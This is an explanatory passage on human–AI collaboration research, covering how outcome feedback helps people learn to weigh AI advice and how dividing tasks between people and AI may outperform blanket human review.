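Users also have to learn how much weight each source deserves. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most experiments overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. Explanations were associated with better results than either partner alone when people got feedback, but with worse results when they didn't. Other differences between the studies may explain these results, but they still give designers a reason to tell users after a seeded test which errors they missed and where they could have found the contrary evidence.

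How organisations divide work between people and AI may matter more than how hard people review the AI's output. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although few of the earlier experiments had tried this. If a test shows that reviewers who see only the system's data lower its accuracy, the organisation should stop asking them for a second opinion on every case. They could spend that time phoning witnesses, requesting new images and correcting old records.
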